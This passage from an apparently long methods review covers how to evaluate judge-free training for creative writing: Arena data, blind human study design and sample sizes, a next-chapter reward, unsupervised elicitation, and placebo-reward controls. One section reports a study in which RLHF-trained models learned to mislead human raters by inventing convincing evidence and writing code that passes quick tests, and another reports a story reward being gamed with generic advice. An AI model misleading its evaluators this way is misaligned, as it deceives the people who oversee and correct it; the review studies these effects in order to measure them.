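A judge-free method that uses no votes in its reward may still start from a model that votes helped shape. Arena states in its *FAQ* that it shares conversations with model providers. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of the site's data by April 2025.

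They also measured how much such data can help by training three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on the same amount of material, with different shares from Arena. They tested the copies on the 500 prompts of Arena-Hard, which come from the site's users. With no Arena data, the model won 23.5% of comparisons against Llama-3.1-8B. With 30% it won 42.7%, and with 70% it won 49.9%. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell slightly.

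Arena objected that the grader was a language model, GPT-4o, and that the experiment included no human votes, which fairly limits what it shows about the public ranking. Arena gave a more direct example in October 2026, when it announced that training the image model FLUX.2-dev on 5 million Arena votes, together with written criteria, had raised it to second place on the live ranking. That ranking was based on new votes, so people did prefer the model's images, but the same public supplied the votes for both training and testing.

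Earlier training on votes affects both the original and the trained model, so it biases a comparison between them only if the judge-free reward amplifies preferences learned from those votes. For example, if earlier training made lively, confident answers more probable because voters liked them, a reward for confidence could strengthen that style further and win the model more votes, even though the reward itself used no votes. SpyRL's detectors could have the same effect if they favor the qualities voters like. One could check this by repeating the training from a model with no preference training and seeing whether voters still prefer the result.

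Since July 2026, Arena has also used an AI judge, a reward model trained on human preferences, to vote on new models, which gives a ranking in under an hour. Arena labels these *AutoEval scores* until enough people have voted, so researchers should check for the label before citing an early score as human evidence.

### Arena in late 2026

Arena now earns money from companies whose models it ranks. Constantin (2026) reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business* that Arena's paid evaluations for AI labs and other firms had reached $100 million in annualized revenue. In October 2026, Arena raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion. This income from evaluations strengthens the case for publishing the score of every variant a company tests, though it doesn't show that the rankings favor customers.

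In June 2026 the site also launched Agent Arena, which ranks models on longer jobs, such as building a website or researching a topic, using measures other than votes. Arena assigns a model to each session at random, so that differences in average results come from the models and not from the users who chose them. By mid-August the ranking covered 1.8 million sessions. Its overall index now combines task completion, praise versus complaints, how well the model follows corrections, and how reliably it runs commands.

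Some of these measures still depend on opinions. At launch, a task counted as a success if the user's last click was "approve". In October, Arena replaced its fixed rule for spotting failed commands with an AI judge, because the rule had flagged correct tests and empty searches as failures. The judge may well be more accurate, but anyone using the score to check a judge-free method would have to account for the judge's errors.

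For writing, task completion may be more useful than a vote between two answers, because a user who approves a draft may have spent an hour revising it with the model. But like other user ratings inside a working product, approval measures satisfaction with the draft, not whether the draft served its purpose.

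## Blind human studies

In a blind human study, unlike on Arena, researchers choose the readers and decide what they see and how long they spend on it.

Blind human studies are slow and expensive, but for stories there is still no good substitute. *StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether existing reward models and AI judges could pick the story people preferred from four written for the same prompt. The best, GPT-4o, was right 66.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. *LitBench* (2025) trained a reward model on Reddit users' votes for stories, then tested it on new AI-written stories with 46 readers, who disagreed with it about 40% of the time. Newer judges may do better, but they still don't reliably match people's preferences. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), people found human and AI stories largely indistinguishable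 in quality, while an AI judge strongly favored the AI stories.

### Designing the comparison

Before collecting any data, the researchers publicly register a plan that states their hypothesis, the number and kind of readers, the rules for excluding careless ones, and the analysis. Without a plan, a team that asks readers about six qualities can report whichever one improved. If training changed nothing and the six tests were independent, at least one would still look significant at the 5% level about 26% of the time.

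The prompts should be ones the team didn't use for training or for choosing a saved version of the model. Each model writes one output per prompt, and the team sends every output to the readers.

Readers, like AI judges, may favor longer answers. To control for this, the team can give both models the same target length, pair outputs of similar length, or adjust for length in the analysis. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) describes a set of writing comparisons in which the texts in each pair are matched for length and have no grammatical or factual errors. Eleven professional evaluators scored the texts after eight hours of practice with the scoring guide. The set includes only pairs on which at least two of three evaluators agreed.

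That last filter makes sense for a benchmark, which needs clear answers, but it would distort a test of a training method. Suppose the trained model is better on 30 of 100 prompts, worse on 10 and equally good on 60. If a tie counts as half a win, its win rate is 60%. Dropping the 60 ties raises it to 75%.

Software then shuffles the pairs and randomly picks which output appears on the left. Readers shouldn't learn the source of any text, even by accident. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), which compares human and AI writing, never told its readers who wrote each text, because people judge writing differently when they think an AI wrote it.

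Readers should also be able to call a tie. If they have to choose, those with no preference will guess, which adds noise. The report should give wins, ties and losses separately, since the win percentage can vary considerably depending on how ties are counted.

Several readers should judge at least some of the same pairs, so that the team can report how often they agree. The usual measure is Fleiss' kappa:

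κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two readers agree on 60% of pairs and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is 0.1 / 0.5, or 0.2. Kappa can be low because the readers were careless, the outputs were about equally good, or the readers have different tastes. The readers' written reasons help distinguish these causes.

### How many judgments are enough

Suppose readers prefer the trained model's story in 80% of 200 comparisons. If the judgments are independent, the standard error is

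√(0.8 × 0.2 / 200) = 0.028

or 2.8 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from about 74.5% to 85.5%.

Judgments from the same reader are usually not independent. Someone who likes spare prose will keep choosing the sparer story. If each reader judges m items and r is the correlation between two judgments by the same reader, the variance grows by a factor called the design effect:

1 + (m − 1) r

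With 20 items per reader and r = 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9. The standard error is multiplied by the square root of 2.9, rising from 2.8 to 4.8 points, and the interval widens to about 71% to 89%. The 200 judgments are as informative as 69 independent ones.

The simplest remedy is to recruit more readers. Having 40 people judge five pairs each, instead of 10 people judge 20 each, lowers the design effect to 1.4 and the standard error to 3.3 points with the same number of judgments. Judgments of the same pair are also correlated, so for a fixed budget, adding prompts usually improves the estimate more than adding readers per prompt. A reasonable compromise is to assign most pairs to one reader each and a smaller set to several readers to measure agreement.

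An 80% win rate is easy to detect, but most real gains are smaller. A study needs about 195 independent judgments for an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 60%, and about 780 for a true win rate of 55%. With a design effect of 2.9, these numbers rise to about 560 and 2,270.

### A reward from the real next chapter

Few teams have tested a judge-free writing method mainly on human readers. Gurung and Lapata (2025) did so in *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation*, with a model that plans the next chapter of a novel. The model receives a sketch of the whole plot, a summary of the story so far, notes on three main characters, the previous chapter and a short synopsis of the next one. It reasons about this material and writes a detailed plan. A frozen copy of the original model then writes the chapter from the plan.

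The reward measures how much the plan helps the frozen copy predict the chapter that the novelist actually wrote. Perplexity, which is lower when a model finds a text more predictable, is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. If x is the story material, a the plan and y the real chapter, the improvement is

I = 100 × (1 − perplexity of y given x and a / perplexity of y given x)

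A plan earns a reward of 0 if I is below 0.05, 0.5 if I is from 0.05 up to 1, 0.9 if I is from 1 up to 2, and 1 if I is 2 or more. If a plan lowers the perplexity from 20 to 19.5, I is 2.5 and the plan earns the full reward. Before training, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's plans had an average I of −0.06, meaning they made the real chapter slightly harder to predict.

No one grades the plans or chapters during training, but human taste still influences the data. Gurung and Lapata chose 30 recent novels partly for popularity and critical acclaim. They trained on 22 and kept four for the final test. They chose which saved version of the model to use by its average improvement on four other novels, without using readers' opinions.

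The readers in the human study worked in creative writing and spoke English as their first language. They were recruited on Prolific, a website for finding research participants. Each comparison between two methods used 20 chapters, five from each test novel, with one reader per chapter. Each judgment took about 30 minutes. The table shows the trained planner's wins, ties and losses against the original model writing without a plan and against the same model writing with a plan from an untrained planner. These counts were calculated from the published percentages.

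| Question | Against no plan | Against an untrained plan |
|---|---|---|
| Plot | 9–3–8 | 10–4–6 |
| Characters | 7–5–8 | 8–7–5 |
| Creativity | 13–4–3 | 12–3–5 |
| Development | 9–3–8 | 10–5–5 |
| Language | 12–5–3 | 10–3–7 |
| Overall preference | 13–3–4 | 11–3–6 |

Gurung and Lapata summarize the trained planner's 13 wins, 3 ties and 4 losses as a 76.5% preference, which leaves out the ties. The planner won 65% of all 20 judgments.

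The right-hand column is the better test of training, because both models write a plan and only one was trained on the reward. Excluding ties, the trained planner won 11 of 17 comparisons overall, and two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time. The 95% interval for its win rate runs from roughly 41% to 83%. Planning without training beat no plan by 12 to 6, so some of the gain in the left-hand column probably comes from planning.

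Agreement between readers was low. On a separate set of 20 pairs, each judged by three readers, kappa was 0.21 for overall preference, 0.22 for creativity and 0.06 for language. These pairs compared no plan with an untrained plan, which Gurung and Lapata expected to be the hardest comparison.

The trained planner's chapters averaged 1,480 words, against 1,487 without a plan and 1,568 with an untrained plan, so length doesn't explain readers' preference for them. Across 60 judgments, readers also tended to prefer chapters whose plans had improved the prediction more, with a rank correlation of 0.33, which modestly supports the reward itself.

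The gain was less clear with a 3-billion-parameter model, which beat the version without a plan by only 9 to 8. According to the abstract, the effect was more pronounced in science fiction and fantasy, but on fantasy the larger trained planner won only as often as it lost against the version without a plan. In early tests, readers almost always preferred the novelists' real chapters to any model's.

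### What happened to the story reward

The same research group later found a flaw that readers of the finished chapters were unlikely to notice. *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata, 2025) reports that the original reward led to repetitive reasoning and generic writing advice, such as to make the chapter interesting. The new reward subtracts a multiple of the plan's improvement on a random chapter from another book, so advice that suits every chapter earns much less. The share of distinct words in the plans rose from 0.046 to 0.136.

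A repeat of the human evaluation with this reward compared five methods, with 20 judgments for every pair. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the new reward ranked first, ahead of the untrained planner. Each method took part in 80 judgments, so this result adds real support. The same group ran both evaluations with the same novels and procedure, so a test by another team on other books would add more.

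Related rewards have worked less well elsewhere. In *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for reasoning that raised the log-probability of a stored answer. On long answers, the trained models almost stopped reasoning and predicted the stored text only as well as models trained to imitate it directly. On mathematical proofs, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's reasoning shrank from 226 tokens to about 5. This doesn't contradict the story result, because the experiment included no human readers or novels and trained the models to produce the answers as well as the reasoning. But it suggests that the story result may not carry over to other long texts.

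### When experts and general readers disagree

Judgments of a model's writing can depend on who is reading. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) ran a preregistered study with 28 writers from leading US graduate programs in creative writing and 516 college-educated general readers. The writers and three AI models, including GPT-4o, wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of famous authors. Both groups compared human and AI passages without knowing which was which.

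The AI models first worked from instructions and sample passages. In a later condition, GPT-4o trained on the complete works of the author it imitated. The table gives the results for writing quality.

| Readers | AI version | Odds ratio for AI | AI win rate | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | instructed | 0.13 | about 27% | 0.41 |
| General readers | instructed | 1.82 | about 57% | 0.08 |
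| Experts | trained on the author | 1.87 | 58% | 0.67 |
| General readers | trained on the author | 5.42 | 70% | 0.12 |

Reading the odds ratios as ordinary odds exaggerates the differences. Each ratio divides the odds of choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human one. In a choice between two passages, this is the square of the ordinary odds, so a ratio of 5.42 means a 70% win rate for the AI passage.

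The experts clearly rejected the instructed AI's writing, while the general readers slightly preferred it. The general readers probably weren't choosing at random, despite their low kappa, because random choices would average out to 50%. They also had to give written reasons, and Chakrabarty and colleagues screened out people who rushed or used AI to write them.

Averaging over enough readers can make up for low agreement. If kappa is treated roughly as the correlation between two readers, the reliability of an average over k readers is

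kκ / (1 + (k − 1)κ)

In the study, three experts and 19 general readers judged each pair. The experts had a kappa of 0.41, which gives their average a reliability of 0.68. The general readers had a kappa of 0.08, which gives their average a reliability of 0.62. The two averages were about equally reliable, and the groups disagreed because they liked different things.

*The Reader is the Metric* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by examining earlier studies with conflicting results. It finds a group of mostly lay readers who value accessible and linguistically rich text, and argues that differences between readers explain much of the conflict. In the study by Chakrabarty and colleagues, clichés explained part of the experts' dislike of recognizably AI-written text, while general readers did not rate such text lower.

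A claim that training improves stories should specify which readers it applies to. If general readers prefer the trained model and experts prefer the original, the method may have made the stories smoother and more conventional. That could be an improvement for someone who wants light entertainment, but calling it better writing in general would be misleading. Pooling the groups would hide their disagreement, since the larger group would dominate the average. If both groups prefer the trained model, the evidence that training improves stories is much stronger.

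Experts have biases too. The 28 expert judges also wrote the human passages, and although they never judged their own, similar training may have given them similar tastes. But they later preferred the AI trained on the author's books, so they weren't simply loyal to their peers.

### When approval rises and correctness does not

Readers can also agree with each other and still be wrong. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this on tasks with known answers. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a reward model usually supplies the reward.

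In the reading task, a model answered a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its answer. One version trained with a reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes, and another with a reward model based on people's judgments of such arguments. In the programming task, the model was rewarded when its program passed the two simplest tests, a rule that imitated the quick checks people made. Wen and colleagues then had 35 experienced readers and 10 student programmers judge outputs from before and after training. The outputs covered 250 questions per task, and the judges had three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program.

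| Task and reward | Rise in approval, in points | Judgments that were wrong, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, judgments of arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. In the second row, the readers did worse than chance. The trained models learned to invent more convincing evidence and to defend wrong answers more consistently. In programming, they wrote code that was harder to follow but passed the tests people tried.

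Lower rater effort doesn't explain the result. Readers used the full three minutes before and after the model was trained, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code. Most individual raters got worse, including 90% of the programmers.

The models were small and are now old, so the exact figures may not hold for current models. Zhou's 2026 experiment with a self-judging model found the same pattern, but it isn't a replication because it had no human raters.

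### Making raters harder to fool

The most obvious remedy is to give readers more time. A passage of 5,000 tokens is about 3,700 words, which takes about 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. Readers in the study by Wen and colleagues had the passage but only three minutes to use it. Access to a source helps only if people have time to check it, or if the model has to cite the exact lines that support each claim.

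A team can also test whether reading time affects preferences by giving some readers a few minutes and others half an hour with the same outputs. If only the hurried readers prefer the trained model's outputs, training has probably improved the first impression more than the writing.

Experts should catch more errors in their own field, but expertise alone isn't enough. The programmers in the study knew the language and could run the code but still accepted nearly half of the wrong programs after training.

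Questions about specific defects may help more than questions about overall preference. Wen and colleagues suggest testing more detailed feedback like this, but they didn't try it. The questions need definite answers. In the story study, asking about "language" or "characters" instead of overall preference didn't produce high agreement. Better questions would be whether a summary contains a figure that isn't in the report, or whether a character knows something that nobody has told them.

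Researchers can check how well readers find such defects by planting some in both models' stories. They could use contradictions like those inserted into some of the stories in Flawed Fictions, a set in which Gurung and colleagues had models look for plot holes. If readers catch 60% of the planted defects and report 12 others per 100 stories, the true number of natural defects is probably nearer 20 per 100, assuming that both kinds are about equally hard to spot. If readers catch fewer of the planted defects in the trained model's stories, training has made its errors harder to see.

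### Methods that never trained on approval

A human study is stronger evidence for a training method that has never used human approval. A reward model built from human judgments shares some of the errors that the study's readers make, so their verdict overstates the gain from training on that reward. Rewarding a model for predicting a novelist's next chapter gives it no direct incentive to impress a hurried reader.

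Wen and colleagues provide some direct support for this. They also trained models on true correctness instead of a stand-in for human approval. Those models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

The advantage is smaller for methods that reward a model for convincing some other reader. If SpyRL's performers find a trick that works on both the detectors and people, it will look like an improvement in a study such as the one with ten doctoral students.

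The starting model can also bias the comparison. The story planner began as an instruction-tuned Qwen model, and companies usually train such models partly on human preferences. As with Arena votes, that earlier training matters only if the judge-free training strengthens habits the model learned from it.

For example, suppose the original model writes in a polished but empty style 30% of the time because earlier raters liked it, and a confidence reward raises this to 60%. The stories are otherwise equally good, and when only one story in a pair has that style, readers choose it 60% of the time. The trained model's story is the only polished one in 42% of pairs, and the original model's is in 12%. The trained model's win rate is then 0.42 × 0.6 + 0.12 × 0.4 + 0.46 × 0.5, or 53%, with no improvement in quality. Even if readers always chose the polished story, the win rate would be only 65%.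 Inherited habits could therefore explain many of the small gains that researchers report. A win rate of 80% would require a much larger change in style, which anyone reading a sample of the stories should notice.

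## Trials on tasks whose answers are known but withheld

When readers disagree about a story, no answer key can settle it. Researchers therefore run withheld-answer trials, in which a judge-free method trains on a task that has a key, such as school mathematics, without access to the answers.

The advantage is that the evaluation shares almost no errors with the reward. In the earlier notation, E = Q + b, and b is close to zero because quality on such a task means a correct answer. Some error remains because the programs that compare answers with the key make mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of faulty rewards, in one of which a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of the correct answers on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and accepted no wrong ones. Rule-based checkers often reject correct answers because of notation or formatting, so a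 method that only taught the model to write answers in the expected form could raise its score by several points.

The design is weakest in moving from the task with answers to the task without them, because a reward can track correctness in mathematics for reasons that don't apply to stories. In a study of majority voting that Gupta and Joshi describe, only 37% of the majority answers were correct at the start of training, but 92% of the rewards were. If the right answer is 12 and the model's most common answer is 15, an output of 9 correctly earns nothing, even though it was compared with the wrong number. This works because wrong answers are scattered. Weak stories often share the same few weaknesses, so agreement among them would not indicate quality.

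### Internal Coherence Maximization

In June 2025, Wen, Ankner and colleagues, a team mostly from Anthropic, published a large trial of this kind in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*. The paper introduced Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which Qiu and colleagues later connected with debate. In ICM, a pretrained model labels a set of examples, for instance by marking worked solutions true or false, and then trains on its own labels.

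The search for good labels uses a score. Let D be the set of examples x_i with their current labels y_i. Then

P(D) = the sum over all i of log P(y_i given x_i and all the other labelled examples)

U(D) = α P(D) − I(D)

P(D), the mutual predictability of the labels, is high when the model can infer each label from the others, which suggests that the labels all reflect one idea. I(D) counts contradictions, such as marking two different answers to one question as true, or ranking A above B and also B above A. The constant α sets the balance between the two terms and usually starts at 50.

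For example, if the model gives each of four labels a probability of 0.9 given the others, P(D) is 4 × log 0.9, or −0.42, and U(D) is −21 before subtracting anything for contradictions. If each probability is 0.6, U(D) is −102. One contradiction lowers U(D) by only 1 point. That probably explains why Wen and colleagues still found many contradictions when they only maximised the score, and why they added a separate step to repair them.

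The search starts with about eight examples labelled at random. At each step it picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labelled examples, and repairs any contradiction by choosing the consistent option with the highest score. It keeps the change if U(D) rises, and if U(D) falls by d, it keeps the change with probability e^(−d/T), where T is a temperature that starts at 10 and decreases during the search. A change that lowers the score by 5 has a 61% chance of being kept at the first step and about a 2% chance at the thousandth. Accepting some bad changes early lets the search recover from a poor start. In a test with an 8-billion-parameter model, starting from eight wrong labels lowered accuracy only moderately.

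The table gives accuracy in percent on held-out examples, after training the same Llama model on labels from different sources.

| Task | ICM's labels | Correct labels | Human labels | GPT-4o's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a school mathematics problem right? (GSM8K) | 77.0 | 78.1 | – | 75.1 |
| Is this answer to a question about a common misconception true? (TruthfulQA) | 90.9 | 92.0 | – | 81.9 |
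| Which response is more helpful and harmless? (Alpaca) | 68.0 | – | 65.5 | 65.2 |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 79.7 | 80.5 | – | 77.0 |

Without training, the models scored about 48% on GSM8K, 60% on TruthfulQA and 50% on Alpaca, so ICM achieved nearly all the improvement possible from training on correct labels. Wen and colleagues write that they first thought the results were too good to be true, so they copied the data into a new file without the answers and ran the method again. One co-author also reproduced the findings with separate code on a different model. Every withheld-answer trial should include a check like this, because answers leaked into the training files would produce the same success.

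The four answer keys differ in quality. For the blog posts, the key is what the bloggers reported about themselves, so it doesn't depend on any rater's opinion. Five hired readers got only about 60% of those pairs right, which makes this the clearest case of a method without labels doing better than people. For GSM8K, Claude 3.5 Sonnet helped to build the key by checking the intermediate steps of each solution. For Alpaca, the task closest to writing, the key is the majority vote of four people, so ICM's 68.0% means it predicted a group's opinion slightly better than a model trained on single opinions did.

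Wen and colleagues also tested whether wrong labels do little harm on these tasks. They made label sets that were as accurate as ICM's but had randomly placed errors, and the model did clearly worse with them. They attribute this to ICM's labels fitting the model's own understanding of the task. If so, ICM's mistakes also fit that understanding and, unlike random errors, form a pattern that a model can learn.

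The researchers then built a task on which ICM had to fail. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote pairs of poems in which only one poem mentioned the sun, and the answer key always marked that one as better. The instructions were only to pick the better poem. ICM did no better than guessing, and no method without labels could have, since nothing in the task revealed the preference for the sun.

Real taste in fiction may be partly like this. ICM can recover an idea of quality that is already prominent in the pretrained model. If an editor wants spare, unsentimental stories but the model rates lush, consoling ones higher, ICM will produce labels that are consistent but wrong for that editor. U(D) would not reveal the problem, because a high score only means that the labels predict one another.

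### From labels to an assistant

Wen and colleagues also tested a variant of ICM on open-ended work. They used it to have the pretrained version of Claude 4 Sonnet label 5,000 pairs of outputs for helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, then trained a reward model on the labels. They trained a second reward model on high-quality human labels. They used each reward model to train an assistant on mathematics, programming and instruction-following, and scored both assistants' responses with a reward model that Anthropic had built for production, based on Claude 4 Opus. The assistants scored about the same on average, but the one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code.

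This is much weaker evidence than the table above, because the final score is a judge model's rating and no people compared the two assistants. The judge and the model that made the labels come from the same generation of one company's models and may well favor similar answers when rating helpfulness.

Other results add to the doubt. The assistant trained without human labels did worse on mathematics and code, where answers are easiest to check, and better on chat, where they are hardest to check. Wen and colleagues also tested the two reward models directly on RewardBench, a collection of response pairs in which the better response is known. The one trained on human labels was more accurate on average. It reached 66% on a set of hard chat comparisons, where most of the reward models they tried scored close to chance. A less accurate reward model can still train a good assistant, so these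 results don't refute the claim, which a blind human study would have tested properly.

### When the conditions are less friendly

The ICM trials used GSM8K and TruthfulQA, where every item has a definite answer and correctness is probably the most noticeable difference between a right and a wrong answer. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, February 2026), a study involving Anthropic researchers, changed those conditions. It tested methods that use no labels and methods that learn from an easy labelled task and aim to do well on a harder one. Some of the methods prompt a model with its own earlier labels, and others look for a direction in the model's internal activity that separates true statements from false ones.

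The first change added a misleading feature. Each item paired a right and a wrong solution to a mathematics problem, and the prompt now said that a professor had given one of the two answers, chosen at random. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Adding exclamation marks and other punctuation to one solution changed the accuracy of most methods by less than 5 points, and changing its tense affected most by less than 2. The loss of accuracy therefore seems to depend on how prominent the feature is to the model.

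Another test used the methods to label politicians' statements as factually correct or incorrect. Although the prompt specified factual correctness, nearly all the methods picked up the most prominent feature instead, producing labels that matched a statement's political leaning better than its truth.

The second change was to unbalance the training data. The task was to tell safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones. Canavan and colleagues measured how often a method ranks a safe sequence above a malicious one, where guessing gives 0.5. When 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe, no method that trained without labels scored above 0.75. A method trained on an easy labelled task reached 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model, but only 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter one. On mathematics, however, two methods did as well or better when every training solution was wrong.

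The third change was to include questions without a correct answer. Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics solutions with political value judgements and measured how much of the variation in a method's scores came from the mathematics. A method that scored both with equal confidence would get 50%, and none reached 60%. Some methods ranked the mathematics solutions well but still scored the value judgements with about as much confidence.

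Canavan and colleagues conclude that earlier evaluations "may have yielded overoptimistic results". They warn that failures could go unnoticed, because people would use these methods on tasks where nobody has the answers to check against. Combining several methods only partly helped.

The study did not test ICM. In its place it used a method that needs less compute, which repeatedly prompts the model with its own previous labels and had produced labels of similar accuracy elsewhere. The study also left out methods that retrain the model, and most of its experiments used a fairly small model. But the researchers gave some methods an advantage they would not have on a task without known answers. When a method found a direction without knowing which end meant "true", the researchers chose the end that scored better against the answers.

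All three conditions seem normal for stories. Length and polish are easier to notice than depth. Nearly all of a modern model's stories are competent, so a training set has few clear failures. In many pairs, neither story is better. If a trial with withheld answers is meant to support a claim about writing, it should therefore include such conditions, for example by pairing correct but plain answers with wrong but polished ones.

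### Gains from a coin toss

A withheld-answer trial can also mislead even when there is no problem with the answers. Shao and colleagues showed this in 2025 by training models on a placebo reward, which carries no information about quality.

Gupta and Joshi report that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards decided by coin toss raised its accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for training with the true answers. The usual algorithm, GRPO, has the model write several answers to each question, then makes answers more probable if their reward is above the group's average and less probable if it is below. Coin tosses are as likely to reinforce a wrong answer as a right one, so one would have expected the model to drift or get worse.

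Random rewards produced almost three quarters of the gain that true rewards did. A judge-free method that added 20 points to this model on this benchmark would therefore have done no better than random rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little under random rewards or got worse, and the gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer mathematics competition.

### Three explanations

One explanation is contamination, meaning that the model had seen the test in training. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and had them continue the text. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time and gave the correct answer to 53.6% of these incomplete problems. The figures for Llama 3.1 8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. Qwen completed none of the problems on a benchmark released after the model.

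Wu and colleagues then generated long arithmetic expressions that no model could have seen. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen on these. Random rewards gave no reliable gain, and reversed rewards quickly ruined the model. They conclude that random rewards had helped the model retrieve memorised answers. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces such retrieval to particular layers of the network. The arithmetic test is an imperfect comparison, because long arithmetic expressions differ from competition problems in other ways besides being new.

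Part of the gain also came from an artificially low starting score. Before this training, the Qwen models did much worse when the test wrapped each question in a chat format they had not been trained on. Much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's later gain only brought it back to the score it already had without that format.

Another possible explanation is clipping. To keep training stable, GRPO limits how much one update can raise a token's probability, typically to 1.2 times its old value. A token with a probability of 0.5 can rise only to 0.6, but for a token at 0.85 the limit would be 1.02, which is above 1, so it never applies. Shao and colleagues proposed that this asymmetry strengthens whatever the model already tends to do, which for Qwen includes reasoning in the style of computer code.

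Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) give good reasons to doubt this in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. In their runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the limit affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and by their calculation its effect was at least 17 times smaller than the rest of the update. When they removed the limit, random rewards often still improved the model.

The remaining explanation for gains from random rewards is that such training can bring out skills a strong model already has. Chen and colleagues found gains in a Llama model that had learned from a stronger reasoning model, and in QwQ-32B, but not in a smaller Qwen model that may also have seen the test. They argue that random rewards do less harm to a model that is usually right. By their formula, if a model writes 16 answers, true rewards give the correct ones a combined push of 4 when eight are correct, but only 1.75 when 14 are. Random rewards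 give them an average push of zero, so the stronger model loses less. This explains why random rewards harm strong models less, but not why those models improve. It also doesn't rule out contamination, since both the base model and the teacher of that Llama model show signs of having seen MATH-500.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that contamination can't be the only explanation. The researchers trained saved versions of OLMo-2, a model whose developers publish its training stages, each on freshly generated arithmetic word problems. The table gives average accuracy gains in percentage points.

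| Stage of OLMo-2's original training | Gain with true rewards | Gain with random rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| End of general pretraining | 79.5 | 4.3 |
| Shortly after switching to selected, task-focused data | – | 26.8 |

In another experiment, two versions of the model trained on the same answers with the same random rewards. When the answers came from the later version, that version gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one gained 2.9. Only the model differed, so it must account for the gap. The gains also depended on the prompt. When random tokens replaced the questions, some runs still made large gains if the prompt kept an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, but there were almost no gains without it.

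These gains are inconsistent. The average gain of 26.8 points came from four of eight runs that ended between 59.0% and 77.5%. Across twelve versions from the later stage, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to that gain of 26.8, and only three versions gained more than 10 points. Mao and colleagues also acknowledge that the model may merely be learning a more reliable way of producing answers. Chen and colleagues cite a study by Oertell and colleagues, which found that random rewards did not consistently help and attributed the reported gains partly to flaws in the evaluation.

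In October 2026, Gupta and Joshi still considered the question open. The explanations can all be partly true. Memorised answers probably account for much of the large gain on MATH-500, while existing ability is needed to explain gains on new problems. Whichever explanations are right, a rise in accuracy after judge-free training doesn't show that the reward favoured good answers.

### Control runs for a judge-free claim

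A before-and-after comparison combines the effect of the reward's information with everything else that training does. To separate them, a team needs a second model that goes through the same training with the information removed:

contribution of the reward = score after training on the reward − score after training on the placebo.

If a confidence reward raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 25 points and a placebo under the same settings raised it by 21.4, the information in the confidence reward contributed 3.6 points of the gain.

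The simplest placebo is a reward set by coin toss, but shuffling the method's real rewards is often better. The team computes the rewards as usual, then reassigns them at random among the outputs for the same prompt. In SpyRL, the vote would run as usual, and the players' rewards would then be shuffled among them. Shuffling keeps the size and spread of the rewards and removes only their connection with the outputs. A second control can reward format alone, to show how much of the gain comes from tidier answers. Gupta and Joshi recommend both random-reward and format-reward baselines.

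The placebo effect may be small in open-ended work. In the BLEU and checklist studies described earlier, random rewards added only about 1 point. Both studies used 7-billion-parameter Qwen models, so a team working with another model would need its own placebo run. In a blind human study, readers should compare the trained model's stories with the placebo model's as well as the original's.

The control must match the method in total computing, prompts, number of outputs per prompt, number of updates and the rule for choosing a checkpoint. If the method uses extra computing for votes or comparisons, one control should use that amount for longer training instead. For a fair comparison, the untrained model should be tested with the prompt format that works best for it.

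One run of each kind is not enough, and reporting only the best of several would be worse. In the OLMo-2 case where half the runs succeeded, the standard deviation between runs was roughly 30 points. Even with eight runs of each kind, the difference between the averages would have a standard error of about 15 points. Most training is much steadier than that, but a team can only find out whether its own is by repeating it.

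Testing a method on several model families helps show whether it works only on one. Gupta and Joshi counted 46 studies that trained a model, and 44 of them used a Qwen model. A method that also works on Llama and OLMo is less likely to depend on one company's training data. Each family needs its own placebo run, because random rewards can also help some models outside the Qwen family.

The test items should be newer than the model or freshly generated. If neither is possible, researchers can run the completion test on the items they have. For summaries, a team can use reports published after the model's release. Story prompts have no answer to leak, but the model's training data may include popular prompts and well-liked stories written in response, so the team should check the model's outputs for copied passages.

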